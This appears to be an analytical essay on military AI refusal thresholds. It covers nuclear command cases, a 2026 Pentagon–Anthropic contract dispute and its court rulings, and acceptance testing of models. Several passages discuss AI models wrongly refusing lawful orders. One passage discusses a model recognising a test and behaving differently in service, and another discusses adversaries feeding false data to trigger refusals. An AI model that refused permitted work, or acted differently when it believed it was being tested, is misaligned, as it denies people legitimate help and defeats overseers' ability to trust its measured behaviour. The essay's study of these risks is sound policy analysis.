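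The facts can change after lawyers approve a target during planning. Officials blamed outdated intelligence for the strike on the school in Minab. A planned strike therefore needs another check just before the weapon is released. This check can be much narrower than the original review, because the system only has to check whether anything has changed, such as whether children are now in the yard. If it aborts by mistake, the force can usually try again the next day.

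Some offensive missions still have strict deadlines, however long the staff spent planning them. If bombers are due to cross a stretch of coast at midnight, a strike on the radar there must succeed by then. If the system wrongly refuses five minutes beforehand, the bomber crews could be killed. The staff should tell the system in advance which strikes other missions depend on, so that it raises any doubts early.

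Targets also differ in why they are fleeting. A launcher about to fire at a town resembles a missile in flight, so the case for obeying quickly is strong. A commander about to leave a house may never attack anyone, so letting him escape may do little harm even if no second chance comes.

How fleeting a target is can also depend on the people hunting it. The team that struck the white Corolla in Kabul had followed it for about eight hours, long enough to get a second opinion on whether the driver was a bomber. An AI system could have asked for that opinion early on, while still watching the car. If it waits until an officer gives the order to fire, asking will look like obstruction. An officer who wants to avoid review can also call any target fleeting, so reviewers should check afterwards how often such claims were true.

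### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest case

The always/never dilemma comes from nuclear weapons, but the threshold formula works worst for them. Nobody has a record of lawful and unlawful nuclear orders to test a system on, and one mistake could kill millions of people.

Another problem is that the formula assumes a wrongful refusal does the same harm wherever designers set the threshold, which is not true of nuclear retaliation. Intercepting a missile saves the people underneath it, whereas nuclear retaliation does not stop the warheads already on their way. It may destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired, but its main purpose, preventing the attack, has already failed. Considered as a single order, retaliation therefore often seems to offer little benefit compared with the deaths it would cause. But an enemy that expects the other side to reason this way has less to fear from attacking.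 Most of the harm from a wrongful refusal therefore comes from what the enemy believes beforehand, and that belief depends partly on where the threshold is.

In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) argues that the United States could reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack. Davis, a former Pentagon official, recalls that even in the mid-1980s, the most credible assessment was that American forces could still retaliate devastatingly after a Soviet first strike. He would reserve the option of launching while enemy missiles are still in the air for times of extreme alert. If he is right, people have time to check a warning, and the case for leaving that judgment to a machine is weaker. A country with a small or exposed arsenal may not be able to wait.

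### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later admitted he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

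Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though people often describe him as the man who refused to launch. His job was closer to that of a decision aid, because he judged whether a warning was good enough to pass on as real. His superiors might also have recognised the false alarm if he had passed it on.

Petrov's case is often used to argue for human judgment, and he did use knowledge that the satellite system lacked. But the crew of the Vincennes also interpreted their instruments according to what they expected, with disastrous results. Doctors who examined the crew's behaviour suggested that they had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. Petrov's expectations happened to be sound, but the same reasoning would have misled him if five real missiles had been coming.

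AI might help with this kind of error by comparing satellite and radar data faster than a person can. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that it could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. But the training data would contain no real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to rely on simulations, and their mistaken assumptions about what an attack would look like could be built into the system.

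### Commitments to human control

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

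The American policy is broader than the statement with China. Because it covers actions that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, it applies to early warning as well as to the launch. The statement with China mentions only the decision, so a country could rely heavily on AI to interpret warnings and still claim to respect it. Russia did not join either commitment.

Neither commitment is a treaty, and a later president can change the American policy, although a Senate bill would set legal limits on AI in nuclear launches. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls human launch authority "a broad political principle" that still has to be turned into operational safeguards. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems, ahead of the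 safety measures needed to manage it.

New agreements will be hard to reach. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may cooperate more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions, partly because concern about military AI has already led to modest progress.

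### Whether a nuclear system should be able to refuse

Some strategists would object that a machine that can refuse orders weakens deterrence. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. If the system detected an attack and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a more junior officer. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

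An experiment gives this concern some support. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Automation may have this effect because it removes human hesitation, so an AI that could refuse to launch might make a threat less credible.

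But the experiment did not compare a machine that always obeys with one that can refuse. Deterrence also doesn't require certainty, since an enemy who expects a 95 per cent chance of devastating retaliation has almost as much reason to hold back as one who is certain of it. The more serious danger is that the enemy might learn to trigger refusals, perhaps by feeding the system false data. If every missile depended on copies of one model, that trick could disable the whole force and so make a first strike more tempting.

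The opposing argument is that a machine unable to refuse removes a last check on unlawful orders, which today must pass through people, some of whom might stop them. During Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, particularly nuclear ones, unless he or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Schlesinger later gave a milder account, saying he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command. If obedient software replaced the people who carry out a launch, they would lose the chance to object. Most would probably obey, but the possibility that they would refuse is the only protection left once an order has passed every authorization check.

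That doesn't mean the software should judge legality instead. Davis wants Congress and the president to warn those involved that a nuclear order may be unlawful if it bypasses standing procedures or shows no sign of a deliberate decision. He would also require an independent authority, such as the defense secretary or congressional leaders, to agree to any first use that Congress has not already approved. A lock that needed a second code could enforce that rule without AI, which would turn part of the legality judgment into an authorization check.

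A third position is that AI should have no part in the launch decision. If people carry out every step, designers don't have to choose between a machine that might disable the deterrent and one that would obey any order. The commitments to human control favor this position, though they are ambiguous about whether a machine may refuse an order. A machine veto that no person could override would take a decision away from humans, but its defenders could reply that human control is meant to prevent launches that no human has properly chosen, and that a veto can't launch anything.

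Keeping AI out of the launch seems the best of these options while nobody can test how well a machine judges nuclear orders. Suppose a refusal function would stop half of all wrongful launches, and the chance of such a launch is 1 in 10,000 a year. If both kinds of war would kill the same number of people, the function is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of an enemy attack by less than 1 in 20,000. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely. Even with AI banned from the launch, an AI warning system could still influence the decision. If it classifies a real attack as a false alarm, or reports a false alarm as a certain attack, it may in effect decide the response before the president is involved. The people who receive its assessment therefore need to see the evidence behind it and have another source to compare it with.

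The table compares the missions. Its last row is a judgment based on the other rows, and an unusual case could justify a different balance.

| | Missile and air defence | Planned strike | Fleeting target | Nuclear retaliation | Nuclear first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes | Days | Minutes or hours | Minutes, or hours if forces can survive an attack | Usually hours or days |
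| Can an officer reverse a wrongful refusal in time? | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Yes, if forces and command survive | Usually |
| Second opportunity | Rare | Likely | Uncertain | Likely if forces survive | Likely |
| Share of orders likely to be unlawful | Very low for missiles, higher for unidentified aircraft | Low after legal review, unless facts change | Probably higher, with less review | Disputed | Disputed, probably higher than for retaliation |
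| Who may die after a wrongful refusal | People the system protects | Often nobody, unless other forces depend on the strike | People the target later attacks | Potentially millions, if deterrence weakens | Depends on the threat |
| Who may die after a wrongful compliance | Airline passengers and friendly aircrew | Civilians at the target | Civilians mistaken for the target or near it | Millions, perhaps on both sides | Millions, perhaps on both sides |
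| Can the system ask a human? | Seldom in time | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if communications survive | Yes |
| Suitable balance | Refuse only on strong evidence of a civilian or friendly target | Defer readily, and check for changes before release | Defer early while watching the target | AI may help check warnings, but people decide and launch | As for retaliation, and a second human authority must agree |

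## Who should set the refusal threshold

If missions need different refusal thresholds, someone must have the authority to set them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the related question of whether a company that supplies an AI model may limit how the armed forces use it. The dispute involved three kinds of control, and people on both sides often treated them as one.

### Contracts, training and live control

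Suppose an officer asks a language model to direct armed drones that choose their own targets, a use the supplier opposes. If the supplier has only banned this use in the contract, the model may still do what the officer asks, and the supplier can complain or sue if it finds out. If the supplier has trained the model to decline such requests, the model may refuse even when the contract allows them. If the supplier has live control of the model, it could block the request as it arrived or switch the model off.

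| | Contract limit | Trained refusal | Live control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop an order at the moment of use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it stop a lawful order by mistake? | Only if officers hold back to avoid a breach | Yes | Yes |
| Who can change it after delivery? | Both parties, by agreement | The supplier, with a new version, and partly the customer, with new prompts | The supplier, at any time |
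| Claude in the Pentagon, early 2026 | Two bans | Some, at a rate nobody has published | None |

Anthropic's bans were contractual, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. A refusal threshold, by contrast, comes mostly from training, along with the system prompt and any filter. A company could accept every lawful use in its contract and still deliver a model that declines half of a planner's lawful requests.

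A contract that requires officers to ask the supplier for permission can have an effect like a refusal, because in an emergency people could die while the officers wait for an answer. But a supplier without live control can't make them wait, so an officer could breach the contract and launch a missile anyway.

### The dispute of 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security risk. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

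That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two bans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

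On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the bans. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

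The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, in papers dated 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

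Two days earlier, Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog article, press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

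Michael later explained the "approval role" in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. In an August 2026 podcast interview, he illustrated the danger with a missile-defence case that left two minutes to act. Anthropic denies this account and says it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

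Both sides may be recalling parts of the same negotiation. A battery that fires at missiles without human approval is arguably an autonomous weapon, so a ban on autonomous weapons would need an exception for it. The talks may have begun with exceptions granted by telephone and ended with a standing exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policies. But if anyone proposed a telephone call, Michael was right to reject it, because there would be no time to negotiate with a missile in the air.

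### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the two designations. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling its maker a sabotage risk.

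Lin also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a model before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, by this reasoning, signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

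On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well. They answered the argument that Anthropic had no back door by saying that it shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

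Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, which is the "always" side of the dilemma.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" in the same law and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception. She believed Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

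The two rulings agree more about the technology than their results suggest. A deployed model does not change, but the next version may refuse more or less often, so the supplier influences the threshold through each new version. The clause in dispute would not have removed that influence. A contractual ban can't shut a model down, and a supplier that had accepted every lawful use could still accidentally deliver an overcautious model.

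The majority's worry makes most sense as a claim about motive, since a company that openly opposes a use has a reason to train its model against that use. The judges' other concern applies to any language model the Pentagon might buy instead of Claude. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

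Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Neither ruling settles how readily a military model should refuse orders.

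### The case for elected control

The Pentagon's position rests on an argument like this:

1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces use AI.
2. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. The law already forbids the uses that should be off limits.
4. So a supplier should let the military use its model for any lawful purpose.

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted the principle of civilian control, which is also the third demand that Feaver and Geers identified in nuclear command. But voters elect Congress as well as the president, so the principle doesn't show that the defence secretary should have the last word.

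Whether a supplier's ban takes a decision away from officials depends on their alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If he did, the company was withholding only its own product. An article in Lawfare argues that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to drop a vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier reserving control over lawful uses, because the military then can't be sure what it will be able to do. A force that has built its planning around one model can't replace it during a campaign, and the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude. The objection would be even stronger if every capable supplier imposed the same ban.

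The most doubtful claim is that the law already forbids the right things. The government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that Congress should change the law, and that a company should not legislate by contract. That answer is good in principle, but it offers no protection until Congress acts.

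Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that a model should never refuse. Shooting prisoners is not a lawful use, so refusing to help with it is consistent with an "any lawful use" clause. The clause defines what the military may ask for but doesn't specify how often the model may err. If officials read it as forbidding nearly all wrongful refusals, they will get a model that hardly ever refuses. A system with a d' of 2 that may refuse only one lawful order in 10,000 will refuse about 4 per cent of unlawful orders.

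### The case for limits set by developers

The argument for letting a developer set limits also has three premises:

1. The developer knows best where its model fails.
2. Some lawful uses would do grave harm, because the model is unreliable or because the law has not caught up.
3. A company may decline to supply its product for uses it considers dangerous.
4. So a developer should be able to rule out those uses.

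Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon probably knows less about these than Anthropic does. But Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and the harm an error causes depends on the mission. A developer can also share what it knows with the military, just as an aircraft manufacturer tells an air force how much stress a wing can take and the air force decides whether a mission justifies the risk.

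Anthropic's two bans have different justifications. The ban on autonomous weapons rests largely on reliability, which others can test, and that justification would no longer hold if a later model proved reliable enough. A better model would make mass surveillance more effective, so the ban on it doesn't depend on the model working badly. A developer has no special expertise in how much mass surveillance a democracy should allow. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". No test can settle a disagreement over values, though a company may still use its values to decide what to sell.

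A supplier's right to decline a sale supports open conditions, but not hidden ones. An army that knows before it signs that a model won't direct autonomous weapons can buy another model for that job, which it can't do if it discovers a hidden refusal in combat. This is a reason to welcome suppliers that state their limits in advance. A government that punishes them for doing so may teach other suppliers to hide their limits, or to drop them against their own engineers' advice.

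Defenders of developer limits can also argue that if a government turns to unlawful methods, a company outside the chain of command might be one of the few remaining checks. The check is weak, though, because such a government could ignore the contract, buy a model that refuses less, or remove the refusals from an open-weight one, as EdgeRunner's researchers largely did. A company's open refusal might still delay the government and alert the public.

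### Five candidates

Commanders have legal authority over their forces and can face trial for their subordinates' crimes. They know the mission best: how soon the target will move, who depends on the strike, and whether anyone can review a doubtful order in time. But few of them know how the model behaves, and a commander who set the threshold would be adjusting a check on their own orders. Commanders also suffer most from wrongful refusals. They should supply the facts that determine how much harm a delay would do, but someone else should decide how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful compliance.

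A defence ministry can buy systems, test them, and write rules that bind every unit. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits that commanders and operators intended, it must stop or ask an operator. This rule for deferral depends on what the commander intended, not on whether the order was lawful. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive covers weapon systems, so it generally doesn't apply to a language model that only helps to plan attacks. A defence secretary can also rewrite it.

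A ministry that chooses the threshold alone will probably drift towards obedience, because it hears about refusals more reliably than about unlawful strikes.

Other governments have not set a numerical threshold either. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Their ministries could test a refusal function during that review, but the article sets no standard for passing the test.

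A legislature has the clearest democratic authority to set limits, since the American Constitution empowers Congress to make rules for the armed forces. The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would require fail-safes in AI systems and human judgment over the use of force, create a repository of AI incidents, and forbid AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. These provisions have no force until both chambers pass them and the president signs them. None would set a refusal threshold, but the repository could help officials estimate how many errors they miss. Lawmakers can't tune a threshold for every mission, and they have little to gain from protecting foreigners who don't vote, so they are better suited to setting outer limits and demanding figures.

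Developers decide what to sell and how to train it, but voters cannot remove their executives. A company may also make its model too cautious because it fears headlines about an atrocity, or too obedient because it fears losing contracts. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic strengthened the fear of losing contracts, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

Courts are the most independent of the five, but they act late, know only what the parties tell them, and could not sensibly choose between thresholds of 9 and 11 per cent. They are also reluctant to intervene in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse quotes the court's concern about "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Lin's ruling shows that a court can still stop the government from punishing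 a supplier unlawfully.

| | Legal authority | Knowledge of the system | Answers to | Likely bias | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Over a force and its missions | Little of the model, most of the mission | Superiors and military courts | Towards obedience | Describe the urgency and risks of a mission |
| Defence ministry | Over purchases and policy | Good, if it tests properly | President or cabinet, and legislature | Towards obedience | Set and test the threshold |
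| Legislature | Over law and budgets | Limited | Voters | Little interest until a scandal | Set outer limits and require reports |
| Developer | Over what it sells | Best on the model, poor on missions | Owners and customers | Either way | Disclose weaknesses and state conditions openly |
| Courts | Over disputes brought to them | Only what the parties present | Higher courts and the law | Deference in wartime | Punish breaches and review abuses |

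The ministry is best placed to decide the details of the threshold because only it has both authority over the whole force and the means to test a model. Its bias is a reason to let others see its figures, but doesn't justify giving the decision to a commander or supplier.

### Setting the threshold in an acceptance test

The Pentagon already tests new Claude models before putting them into service, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these acceptance tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A written ratio of ten to one means little until someone checks which orders the model refuses. Officials can use acceptance tests to measure that threshold instead of arguing about a supplier's intentions.

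The ministry would first choose a cost ratio for each kind of mission. Testers would then give the model orders that military lawyers had already labelled lawful or unlawful. If they used 1,000 lawful and 200 unlawful orders, a model with a d' of 2 and the right threshold for a ratio of ten should wrongly refuse about 36 of the lawful orders and wrongly obey about 84 of the unlawful ones. A test of this size would usually estimate the rate of wrongful refusal to within about one percentage point and the rate of wrongful compliance to within about seven. Ministry officials could then adjust the prompt, ask the supplier for more training or reject the model.

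They would need to repeat the test for every new version. Suppose an update wrongly refuses only 10 of the 1,000 lawful orders but obeys 126 of the 200 unlawful ones. Its d' is still 2, and only the threshold has moved. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful, total harm would rise from about 119 units to 135. Commanders would still welcome the update, and a ministry that measured only refusals of lawful orders would call it an improvement.

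This kind of testing also addresses part of the appeals court's concern. The Pentagon can still update its systems, keeping the old version running until the new one passes. It also wouldn't depend entirely on the supplier's good faith, because the tests would reveal a broad increase in refusals whether or not the supplier caused it deliberately.

A test could miss a narrow change. If a model refused only orders that concerned one country, a test without any such orders would not detect the problem. Such narrow refusals can occur without sabotage, as when the closed models in Li and colleagues' study all refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict. Testers should use orders from every region where the force might fight, and keep them secret so that no developer can train for them. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in service, so the ministry would have to continue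 checking samples of real orders.

A passing result also depends on the ministry's choice of ratio and on the lawyers who label the orders. A ministry that wanted an obedient model could choose a low ratio or have its lawyers label doubtful strikes lawful. Congress could require an independent office to run the test and report both error rates to its committees, in secret if necessary. The developer could see its own model's results, which would help it fix mistakes and decide whether it still wanted to sell.

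Officials may need to change a threshold quickly when a war starts. They could test several settings in advance, such as one for ordinary planning and another for defence against a mass missile attack. A commander could then ask for a setting whose error rates the ministry already knew, instead of having an engineer write a new prompt overnight.
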